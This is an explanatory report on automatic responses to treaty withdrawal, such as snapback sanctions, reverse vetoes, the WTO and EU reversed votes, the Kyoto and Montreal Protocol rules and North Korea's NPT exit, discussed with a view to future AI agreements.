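# Snapback mechanisms and other automatic responses to treaty exit

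## What an automatic response to treaty exit is

An automatic response to treaty exit is a consequence that states agree on in advance and that takes effect without a new collective decision when one of them leaves or breaks their agreement. Sanctions may return, inspectors may keep their access to certain sites, or a supplier may gain the right to demand its equipment back. The best-known type is the snapback, in which measures that states had lifted return unless a body votes to keep them lifted. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers had a snapback, which France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked in 2025. People drafting possible international agreements on artificial intelligence now have to decide whether to include an automatic response.

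Without such a rule, the remaining states have to agree on a response after the exit. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, studied the closely related problem of how to respond to arms-control violations. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator unless the violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. A year later he asked, "After detection—what?", and warned that a state will cheat if it expects to discourage, circumvent or absorb the reaction.

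Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, drew on the cases of Iraq and North Korea and found many reasons why governments hesitate to act. Some permanent members of the UN Security Council wanted to resume the oil trade with Iraq. Russia saw frustrating American aims as part of its role. Middle Eastern governments saw little threat to themselves in North Korea's weapons programme, and East Asian governments saw little in Iraq's. A government that would rather not act can also dispute the evidence, which is easier than agreeing to penalties. Iklé had added that an injured state may not want to risk its larger plans over a violation already committed, and that the world's public soon forgets. Such hesitation favours the state that has left the treaty, since it only has to wait.

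### How the Security Council votes

Serious cases tend to end up at the Security Council, because its decisions bind every UN member. The Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, a decision needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto a draft on a non-procedural matter by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain, and the draft still passes if it has nine votes, as the United Nations' guide to the *voting system* explains.

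The United Nations Security Council imposes binding sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations, and can authorise force if it considers those measures inadequate.

In September 2026, eleven members of the Security Council voted for an American draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran for another year, and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*. Agreement on the Council has also become rarer in general. Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the Council adopted 44 resolutions in 2025, the fewest since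 1991, and that only 61.4 percent of them had the support of all fifteen members. Those figures cover every subject on the Council's agenda, so they are a rough guide at best to how it would vote on a particular treaty exit.

Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, points out that any permanent member can also use its veto to block the repeal of a resolution, and that the United States used this power to keep sanctions on Iraq after the first Gulf War. Drafters can make use of this with a reversed vote, a rule under which the penalty for leaving a treaty takes effect unless a vote stops it. A single permanent member can then keep the penalty in place by blocking that vote, whereas under the ordinary rule it could protect the state that left by blocking the penalty.

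### Breach, lawful exit, and exit after breach

A state that breaks a treaty without leaving it is still bound by it, and inspectors keep whatever rights they had. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for how treaties begin, operate and end, provides the remedies. If a state violates a provision essential to a treaty's purpose, the other parties can unanimously suspend or terminate the treaty, either with that state alone or among all parties. A party that the breach specially affects can, on its own, suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. These remedies are awkward for arms control treaties, because suspension also releases the violator from the limits that the others wanted it to observe.

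A state can leave a treaty without violating it, either in the way the treaty allows or at any time if all the other parties consent. Where a treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must then give twelve months' notice. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, allows a party to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council, with a statement of those events. Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, explain that the notice period was meant to give the Council time to deal with a withdrawal that might threaten the peace. The state can also reconsider during that period, since it can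 revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect.

According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States used the exit clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because its planned missile defences would have violated the treaty. When a state leaves under an exit clause, the other parties cannot treat its departure as a breach. The UN Security Council can still act if it finds a threat to the peace, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter does not require a treaty violation. The extent of this power is open to dispute. In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (2012), the law professor Daniel Joyner argues that the Council would exceed its authority if it ordered a state back into the NPT. In 2009, however, the Council demanded that North Korea return to the treaty.

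The hardest case is a state that violates its obligations and then invokes the exit clause so that the rules it broke no longer bind it. SIPRI describes North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT in these terms. Joyner disputes this description because, on his reading, North Korea had arguably broken only its safeguards agreement, the separate accord that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect a country's nuclear material, and not the NPT itself. If a clause applies only to states that leave "after violating the treaty", a departing state can therefore dispute whether it ever did.

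### Responsibility after withdrawal

Under the customary rule, a state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for its earlier violations. The usual statement of this rule is Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, which says that withdrawal releases a state from performing the treaty in future but does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation that the parties created by carrying out the treaty before the withdrawal took effect.

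Governments broadly accept that a state which leaves a treaty before remedying its violations remains accountable for them. The United States took this position at the 2005 NPT review conference (speech excerpted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Twelve states, including Australia, Germany, Japan and Nigeria, repeated the principle in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Consequences of the exercise of the right of withdrawal* (2022). Joyner calls it a simple application of well-established law.

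Its practical effect is much less clear. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that has committed a wrong must stop it and make full reparation for the injury. Once the withdrawal takes effect, the same conduct no longer breaches the treaty, so there may be nothing left to stop. Joyner observes that reparation requires someone to identify the injured states and work out what would make good their injury. Neither is easy when the wrong is a secret weapons programme that has not yet harmed anybody. He agrees with another lawyer, Matthew Happold, that this body of law applies in theory but has little relevance in practice. Article 70 can even help the withdrawing state, because it preserves rights as well as obligations. Joyner reads it as letting a state that has withdrawn keep the nuclear technology it acquired as a party, unless a specific supply agreement provides otherwise.

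But the article's rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree". States negotiating a treaty can therefore write different consequences into it, such as an automatic response.

### The parts of an automatic response

Drafters of an automatic response have seven things to settle.

| Part | What it fixes | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that starts the process | A notice of withdrawal; an inspectorate's finding; one state's belief that another is in breach |
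| Who may invoke it | Whose act counts | Any party; a group of parties; an official; nobody, if the event alone is enough |
| Clock | The time between trigger and consequence | None; thirty days; the length of the notice period |
| Outcome if nobody acts | What happens when the clock runs out | The consequence follows; the complaint lapses |
| Measures | What the departing state faces | Sanctions; continued inspection; return of equipment |
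| Who executes them | Who does the work | Governments; suppliers; inspectors; machines |
| Expiry date | When the arrangement ends | A fixed year; never |

Galbraith studied clauses that let someone other than the Council end a resolution, and sorts them by who can act, on what standard and how fast. The Council had used a few before the Iran deal. In 1995 it provided that sanctions connected with the Yugoslav war would end a fixed time after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had all signed the Dayton peace accords. In 1999 it provided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden. Both clauses were written to remove penalties, but the same mechanism can as easily impose them.

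An official who applies a precise test has little to bargain with, but a state that can trigger the response based on its own belief can threaten to do so and ask for something in return. It can also act arbitrarily. Galbraith thinks the Iran clause, which one state can trigger based on its own belief, guards only narrowly against arbitrary use, and recommends higher thresholds for most future resolutions.

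Some automatic responses take effect without anyone invoking them. Roberts notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits sales of certain chemicals to states outside it, so a party that withdrew would become subject to the ban. When a response does have to be invoked, a single government with the right to do so can hesitate, as groups do. Galbraith expects such governments to be cautious because a state that acts alone faces the political consequences alone, because the target may rush to do as much harm as it can before the response takes effect, and because governments tend to prefer the status quo. An expiry date on the right encourages the government to act, since it must use the right before then or lose it.

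### Legal effect and execution

A measure can be legally binding without anyone carrying it out. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council makes decisions and Article 48 requires member states to carry them out, directly and through the international agencies they belong to. In practice, customs officers, bank regulators and port authorities in nearly two hundred countries do this work. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, explained in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that the Council has little leverage to make states implement even its binding resolutions and essentially relies on them to do so.

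Governments may gradually stop carrying out a measure that remains legally in force. Roberts wrote in 2001 that the sanctions on Iraq remained in place while defectors steadily reduced the country's isolation. Governments that do not want to carry out a measure may also deny that it binds them. In the debate over the Iran panel in September 2026, Russia said that the underlying resolution had expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

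The choice of legal instrument also affects which states an automatic response binds. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. If the departing state's main trading partners never joined the treaty, an automatic trade ban in it will not bind them. A Security Council resolution would bind them as UN members, but it can be adopted only if no permanent member vetoes it.

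### A simple test of deterrence

Iklé's condition, that the consequences must outweigh the gains, can take the form of an inequality. Let G be what a state gains by leaving and C the cost to it of the penalties if everyone applied them in full. Let q be the chance that the penalties take legal effect, and e the share of them that states actually execute. The state stays if

G < q × e × C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 40 and C is 100.

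| Rule | q | e | Expected cost (q × e × C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | 0.2 | 1 | 20 | The state leaves |
| Automatic rule, half executed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45 | The state stays |
| Automatic rule, poorly executed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 27 | The state leaves |

An ordinary vote doesn't deter this state from leaving because the vote would probably fail, even though every state would carry out the penalties if it passed. The automatic rule makes it nearly certain that the penalties take legal effect (q = 0.9), so the state's decision depends on how many of them are carried out. It stays if that share is above about 44 percent and leaves if it is lower. The expected penalty is still higher under the automatic rule than under the vote until the share drops to about 22 percent.

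The two probabilities are unlikely to be independent. When a sanctions resolution passes an ordinary vote, all five permanent members have at least acquiesced, and they include some of the governments whose cooperation matters most. An automatic rule can bring penalties into force over the objections of one or two of them, so it may raise q while lowering e. Setting e at 1 for the ordinary vote is still generous, as the sanctions on Iraq showed.

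Iklé distinguished military measures that merely restore the situation before the agreement from those that go further and punish. He expected restoration to deter weakly, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than before and one who escapes detection comes out ahead: "heads you lose, tails we're even". A snapback of sanctions has the same weakness. It restores penalties the state has already lived under and does not recover what the state earned while they were lifted.

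The inequality leaves out delay and retaliation. The gain from leaving may come within months while sanctions take years to hurt, and a government that expects to have a weapon by then will discount them heavily. Davenport warned in 2025 that restoring UN sanctions could provoke Iran into leaving the NPT, in which case a response to breach would have caused an exit. Penalties also hurt the states that impose them, and the expectation of that harm lowers e.

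The inequality also leaves out states that never join. A government that foresees a harsh automatic penalty for leaving may refuse to sign, or may insist on weaker obligations in exchange. By contrast, Galbraith cites work by the legal scholar Laurence Helfer, who found that easy exit clauses can draw more states into a treaty and let them accept deeper commitments. But an automatic response also gives the states granting concessions a kind of easy exit. They can agree to lift sanctions more readily if they know they can reimpose them.

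## Early automatic rules in trade, environmental and budget law, 1987–2011

States were writing automatic responses into trade and environmental treaties almost thirty years before the Iran deal, with mixed results. Nearly every state joined the treaties that cut off trade with non-members. But the European Union never collected fines for excessive deficits, even after it changed its voting rule so that fines would take effect unless a qualified majority of member states voted against them. Canada avoided a climate penalty by leaving the treaty that contained it.

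### Trade limits on states outside a treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its Article 4 restricts trade with states that are not parties. The original wording, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the listed chemicals from these states within a year of the protocol's entry into force. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties, although a party could object to the list.

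The rules on exports were weaker at first. From 1993, the original text prohibited only developing-country parties from exporting the chemicals to non-parties. Industrialised exporters faced an accounting rule instead. The protocol caps each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Under Article 3, as printed in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, from 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party would therefore count as having consumed 100 tonnes, not 80, and would have to cut its own use to make up the difference. The parties later replaced this arrangement with an export ban for everyone, which stands in UNEP's current *Article 4*.

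The article works as an automatic response to exit, although it does not mention withdrawal. A party that wants to leave gives notice, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later. From that day it is a "State not party to this Protocol", and the bans that all the remaining parties already apply to such states extend to it. Nobody has to prove a violation, choose a penalty or call a vote. A vote can only help the departing state, because a meeting of the parties may exempt a non-party from the bans if it finds that the state fully complies with the protocol's limits and has reported its data. The bans therefore mainly threaten states that leave in order to make or use more of the chemicals. A party that stays but rejects an amendment covering a new chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. Bans on supplying AI chips to states outside an agreement would work the same way.

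All 193 members of the United Nations have joined the protocol, and none has left. It is hard to say how much the trade rules contributed, because countries had other reasons to join. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs, and China and India joined over the next two years. Industry also found substitutes for CFCs more cheaply than many had expected. The clearest case of the trade rules having an effect is South Korea, an example from Duncan Brack's study of the rules for the London research institute Chatham House. South Korea first expanded its own CFC production, then saw that it would lose export markets, and joined in 1992.

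The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's wide membership, but stresses that their effect depends on the members' share of the market. If a treaty's members account for 20 percent of the market in a product, a state that leaves can still trade with the other 80 percent, and the ban may hurt the members more than it hurts that state. If they account for 95 percent, it has almost nobody left to trade with. The threat is therefore weakest in a treaty's early years, or when several large producers leave together. No party has ever left the Montreal Protocol, so its bans have never been used to bring a state back, and there is better evidence that they persuaded states to join than that they kept states from leaving.

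The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has similar rules for chemicals, which it lists in three schedules graded by danger. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have used as weapons or could easily use, such as sarin. According to OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide by the convention's inspectorate, these have very limited peaceful uses, if any. The WTO explains that a party may transfer them only to another party. Schedule 2 includes chemicals with some industrial uses, and the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* describe a ban on importing them from non-parties or exporting them to non-parties after 28 April 2000. Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, remain open to trade, but a rule of BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, requires the exporter to obtain a certificate from the importing government.

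These limits had some influence in the United States, whose chemical industry warned before the Senate's 1997 vote that staying outside the convention could cost it up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved ratification five days before the convention entered into force. But Egypt and North Korea have never joined, and Israel has signed without ratifying. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after more than a decade of the Schedule 2 ban. A government that values chemical weapons, or wants to keep them as a bargaining chip, will probably not give them up for easier access to industrial chemicals.

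### Caron's reverse veto

The Montreal Protocol needs no vote to impose its bans. Where an institution does vote on penalties, much depends on what happens if the vote fails. In a 1993 article on the Security Council's legitimacy in the *American Journal of International Law*, the law professor David Caron gave the name "reverse veto" to a permanent member's power to keep sanctions in place by blocking their repeal. The United States could do this with the embargo on Iraq because the Council had imposed it in August 1990 without an end date.

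Caron considered the reverse veto a defect because a government that votes for open-ended sanctions gives up control over how long they last, and because measures that continue against the wishes of most of the Council look less like the will of the international community. He suggested that the Council could include a different voting rule for ending sanctions in the resolution that imposes them. The drafters of Resolution 2231, which endorsed the Iran deal in 2015, used the reverse veto deliberately, and Caron's objection applies to their design too.

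### The World Trade Organization's reversed vote

Trade negotiators adopted a reversed vote because a state that lost a dispute could block retaliation against itself. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization (WTO), member states authorised retaliation by consensus, which required the losing state's consent. They authorised it once in almost fifty years, in 1952, when they allowed the Netherlands to limit imports of American wheat flour.

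Since 1995, a consensus has been needed to block action rather than to approve it. Under the WTO's dispute settlement rules, a panel decides whether a member has broken a trade agreement, and either side can appeal to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body. The members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt the ruling unless they all agree not to. The loser then has a reasonable period to comply, normally no more than fifteen months. If it does not, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation within twenty days, the winner may ask for permission to suspend trade concessions, which usually means raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The Dispute Settlement Body must grant the request unless every member agrees to reject it, which the winner can always prevent because it is a member itself.

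The loser can still ask an arbitrator to review the amount of retaliation, which must equal the harm that the violation causes. The retaliation must stop once the loser complies. If every stage takes as long as its normal limit allows, a complainant that wins on appeal waits about 29 months from the creation of the panel: twelve for the proceedings, fifteen for compliance and two for arbitration. A government can break the rules for two years or more and then comply without owing anything for the harm done in the meantime.

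Few disputes reach the retaliation stage of this process. Vidigal (2022), in *Remedies and Compliance*, counts 205 original panel reports by the end of 2019, but only 14 disputes that had reached arbitration over retaliation. By June 2022 the members had authorised retaliation in 16 disputes. According to Vidigal's table, the complainants had retaliated in six of these and had not in nine. The entry for the latest case, which China won against the United States that January, is blank. Froese (2024), in *Negative Reciprocity*, counts differently and finds 26 authorised cases, 18 of them against the United States.

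A complainant may not retaliate because it has already got what it wanted. In 2015 Canada and Mexico won the right to retaliate over American origin-labelling rules for meat, and the United States changed the rules before either country raised a tariff. Vidigal lists three disputes in which the loser complied after retaliation was authorised but before it began, and three more in which it complied after retaliation began. He concludes that retaliation works best as a threat, because a government that lets the tariffs take effect has usually decided that it can tolerate them.

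In other disputes the reversed vote made authorisation to retaliate certain, but the complainant was too weak to use it. Antigua and Barbuda won the right in 2007 to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year to the United States, which had restricted online gambling from the islands. According to Froese, the country could have ignored American copyrights up to that value but never did, because it depends on imports from the United States and feared the consequences. South Korea won a dispute over washing machines and also did not retaliate, to avoid further angering the Trump administration.

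Vidigal takes the small number of retaliation cases as a sign that more than 90 percent of disputes ended in compliance or a settlement. But some complainants may have given up earlier because they had no means of retaliating, and their cases would be counted the same way. Taylor, in *Beyond Retaliation*, studied the disputes that did reach retaliation and found that losing states had used the rules to avoid compliance for long periods, in some cases permanently.

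There was also a gap at an earlier stage, because members fill vacancies on the Appellate Body by ordinary consensus. The United States blocked appointments until, in late 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. A losing state can now appeal to a body with no judges. Members cannot adopt the panel's ruling while the appeal is pending, so the steps that lead to retaliation never begin. By the end of 2022 all seven seats were empty and 25 appeals were waiting, according to the WTO. CSDS (2026), a Brussels research centre, still described the Appellate Body as paralysed in July 2026. The reversed vote continues to work for disputes that get past this point. The WTO (2025) announced that in December 2025 members had authorised the European Union to retaliate against the United States over duties on ripe olives. Anyone designing an automatic response therefore has to check every step that comes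 before it, since an opponent can prevent the response by blocking any one of them.

### The European Union's reversed vote on budgets

The European Union tried a reversed vote during the euro crisis. Its members had agreed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), but national finance ministers, meeting in the Council of the EU, had to vote for any penalty. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) requires the European Commission, the Union's executive, to recommend a fine of 0.2 percent of a euro-area country's GDP within twenty days of the Council finding that the country has not acted to correct an excessive deficit. The fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council, a weighted majority of governments, rejects it within ten days.

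Two steps in this procedure still depend on judgement. The Council must first find, by an ordinary vote, that the country failed to act. The Commission may then recommend a lower fine or none, because of exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country.

Spain and Portugal showed in 2016 how much the second step matters. On 12 July the Council found that neither had taken effective action. This legally obliged the Commission to propose a fine, according to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016). Spain's could have reached €2 billion, Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes cancelling sanctions against Spain and Portugal* (2016) reported. The Commission found no exceptional economic circumstances in Portugal's case, but Portugal asked for a fine of zero, citing its past spending cuts and reforms. On 27 July the Commission recommended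 cancelling both fines. Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner for economic affairs, said that even symbolic sanctions "would not have been understood by the public", The Local reported.

Under the reversed vote, the Commission's proposed cancellation then took effect automatically because no qualified majority formed against it within ten days, as The Portugal News explained. Governments that wanted a fine would have needed the same large majority that the rule was meant to require of governments opposing one. Reversed voting makes any proposal harder to block, and in this case the proposal came from a political body.

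The Union has never fined a government for an excessive deficit, but it fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 and Austria about €27 million in 2018 for misreporting budget statistics, under another article of the same regulation. That article has no reversed vote, so the Council approved both fines by ordinary vote. The sums were small and the misconduct was in regional governments, which probably made agreement easier.

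### Kyoto's penalty and Canada's exit

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries over a first period from 2008 to 2012. Its parties later agreed on the consequences for a country that exceeded its limit. It would have to make up 1.3 times the excess in the next period. In the meantime, it would lose the right to sell emission credits and have to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

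Suppose a country emits 1,100 units against a limit of 1,000, and its allowance for the next period is also 1,000. The penalty deducts 1.3 × 100 = 130 units from that allowance, leaving 870. Of the 130 units, 100 replace the excess and 30 are a surcharge, equivalent to interest of about 5.4 percent a year over five years. If the country emits 1,100 units again, it exceeds its reduced allowance by 230, and 1.3 × 230 = 299 units are deducted from its allowance for the third period. The deductions grow quickly, but they always come out of a future allowance.

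Countries could still avoid the penalty in several ways. A country could cancel it in advance by negotiating a larger allowance for the next period, or it could refuse a next target altogether, as Japan and Russia did while remaining parties. The penalty was also not legally binding, because the protocol required an amendment for that and the parties adopted these rules by an ordinary decision instead. A country could also withdraw on one year's notice.

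Canada had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17 percent above it. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the protocol, and said meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, largely for buying credits abroad. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first five-year commitment period ended and well before anyone could formally determine whether Canada had exceeded its limit. The rule that a state remains responsible for earlier violations was of little use, because the limit applied to the five years as a whole and Canada could argue that it had left before breaking it. The other parties criticised the decision but imposed no penalty.

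Canada may not have left because of the 1.3 rule. Kent spoke of the cost of compliance, and Canada had already said it would not accept a target for the second period, so there would have been no allowance from which to deduct the 130 units. But the rule gave Canada no reason to stay, because the penalty applied only to members. A member can compare the penalty for a breach, P, with the loss from leaving, L, and choose the smaller. Raising the surcharge from 1.3 to 2 would have increased P without changing L, and so would have made leaving more attractive.

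A country is deterred from leaving a treaty by whatever it would lose as a non-member. A country that left the WTO to escape retaliation would lose its right to the low tariffs that all other members have promised it, which is usually worth far more than the penalty. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans apply to states outside it. The Kyoto Protocol had no equivalent, so a country outside it could trade as freely as before.

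## North Korea's exit and the slow response, 1993–2006

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, like the Kyoto Protocol, set no penalty for leaving. Its drafters let the UN Security Council decide how to respond when a state gave notice. North Korea was the first state to give notice, and the Council imposed its first restrictions 42 months after the country's final announcement in January 2003.

### The exit terms

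Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests (text from UNODA, the UN disarmament office).

American and Soviet negotiators took most of this wording from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They added requirements for notice to the Council and a statement of the events, according to Nielsen and Simpson's (2004) comparison of the two clauses. Brazil complained that the additions would limit the right to withdraw. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, the Soviet delegate agreed but justified them by citing the Council's responsibility for international peace.

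The departing state still judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. The law professor Frederic Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, wrote that customary law arguably requires the state to decide in good faith, but that the NPT has no procedure for checking whether it did. The duty to give reasons has not yet restrained any state. Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, found neither North Korea's reasons for its exit nor the American reasons for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty persuasive.

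### Two notices, ten years apart

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 at the urging of the Soviet Union, which apparently would not supply two reactors otherwise, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). The safeguards agreement that the treaty requires came into force only in April 1992. IAEA inspectors soon found that North Korea's declared plutonium did not match their analysis of its nuclear waste, which suggested that it had made more. North Korea refused to let them visit two sites that seemed to hold such waste. In February 1993 the agency for the first time invoked its right to a special inspection, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The dates here and below come mainly from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

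The Security Council now had the three months that Article X was meant to give it. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Council. Bunn and Rhinelander write that four of the five permanent members and most of the others seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, but that China opposed this. The resolution of 11 May therefore only called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Pakistan abstained, according to the United Nations. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it during talks with the United States.

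Those talks produced the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring, and an American-led consortium promised two reactors and deliveries of fuel oil. The freeze lasted eight years. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the consortium stopped the oil deliveries beginning that December. North Korea responded by lifting the freeze. It began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling the agency's cameras on 22 December, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave.

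On 10 January 2003, North Korea declared "an automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the NPT. It also declared itself free of its safeguards agreement and said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons. The full statement is in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*.

### One day or three months

North Korea told the other parties that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, reasoning that it had served all but the last day of its notice in 1993. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, replied that a decision to withdraw takes effect only after three months. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (Du Preez and Potter, 2003) described this as the general view in April 2003, which put the exit at 10 April.

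The NPT has no provision for suspending a notice of withdrawal. The Vienna Convention allows a state to revoke a notice before it takes effect, and if North Korea's suspension amounted to a revocation, it had to submit a new notice and a new statement of reasons. Otherwise any state could suspend its notice after 89 days, wait ten years and then leave on one day's notice, giving the UN Security Council no time to consider the case. In its defence, North Korea could cite its June 1993 joint statement with the United States, which by its account recorded a moratorium lasting "as long as it deemed necessary".

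Kirgis thought that a withdrawal might be valid even if the notice was too short. Article X words the three months' notice as a promise by the departing state, and does not clearly make it a condition of withdrawal. On this reading, North Korea had broken a promise but still left the treaty, and any state that could show harm from the short notice was in theory entitled to some reparation.

By 10 April both counts of the notice period had run out, so from then on the dispute mattered only to governments that considered the January notice void. The parties never settled North Korea's status. Kucia's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* reported that Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the treaty's official records, could not agree on it. When the parties met in Geneva that spring, the Hungarian chairman, László Molnár, kept North Korea's nameplate himself so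 that the meeting would not have to decide whether to display it. The chair of the 2005 review conference did the same.

Governments had reasons to leave open whether North Korea had left the treaty. The International Peace Institute points out that if North Korea later returned, the treaty would have no official withdrawal on its record. Recognising the exit would also have forced the parties to choose between doing nothing and penalising a state for using a right that Article X grants. Doing nothing would have suggested that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave. Recognition would also have created a new kind of nuclear-armed state, one that had promised as a party never to build the weapons. North Korea itself has no doubt that it is out, and Euronews (2026) reported that it said in May 2026 that the NPT would not bind it "under any circumstances whatsoever".

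### Why the inspections ended with membership

Article III of the NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. These safeguards serve only to verify that the state is keeping its promises under the treaty, so the safeguards agreements last only as long as membership does. Article 26 of North Korea's agreement, published as the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), keeps it in force only "as long as" North Korea is a party to the NPT. The automatic consequence of exit therefore favours the departing state, because inspectors lose their rights just when other governments most want to know what it is doing.

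North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, but the agency maintained that the safeguards agreement still applied regardless of membership.

A small part of the inspections could in principle have survived. In 1977, before it joined the NPT, North Korea had accepted safeguards on a Soviet-supplied research reactor and one other research facility. Article 23 of the 1992 agreement suspended these earlier safeguards only while that agreement was in force, so on its wording they would resume when it lapsed. But they did not cover the reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon that North Korea used to make plutonium for weapons.

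On 12 February 2003 the IAEA's board declared that the 1992 agreement "remains binding and in force" (IAEA 2003). That was consistent with the three-month count of the notice period, under which eight weeks remained. The agency still lists the agreement without an end date in its *Country Factsheets Democratic People's Republic of Korea*. But North Korea had expelled the inspectors before it announced its exit, so the agency could not have carried out inspections even if its right to do so had been undisputed.

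### From referral to sanctions

The board reported North Korea to the Security Council in the same resolution. The vote was 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003). The Council took eight weeks to meet. China and Russia objected to its involvement, and on 8 April China held up a critical statement because it would "complicate" diplomacy. Members met privately on 9 April, the last day of the three months, and their president then told reporters that they were concerned and would follow developments.

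China was only one cause of the slow response. Du Preez and Potter report that the United States helped put North Korea on the Security Council's agenda but did not press for action. The Council was bitterly divided over the invasion of Iraq, and North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

Diplomacy moved to talks among China, Japan, Russia, the United States and the two Koreas, which began in August 2003. North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, and that year it also unloaded enough spent fuel from its reactor to make an estimated one to three more. In September 2005 it promised to abandon the weapons and return to the NPT. Rejoining the treaty had become something it could offer in exchange for concessions. The talks stalled again within two months.

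The Council acted only after North Korea fired seven missiles in July 2006. Resolution 1695, which the Council adopted unanimously on 15 July, required states to prevent transfers of missile-related goods, technology and money to North Korea's weapons programmes. The resolution did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, because China had threatened to veto a Japanese draft that did. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October. Five days later the Council adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII, again unanimously. This resolution banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programmes, banned sales of luxury goods to the country, and ordered states to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in those programmes.

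The Council also demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT and comply with "the obligations applicable to parties" to the treaty, as quoted by Hiroshima for Peace. This wording left open whether North Korea was still a party.

| Months counted from | To Resolution 1695 | To Resolution 1718 |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA board's first finding of a breach, 1 April 1993 | 159 | 162 |
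| The announcement of exit, 10 January 2003 | 42 | 45 |
| The end of three months' notice, 10 April 2003 | 39 | 42 |

Even these figures overstate how readily the Council responded to North Korea's exit, because it was reacting to missile tests and a nuclear explosion. If North Korea had built its weapons without any tests, it might have avoided UN sanctions for much longer.

### Would an agreed response have changed the outcome?

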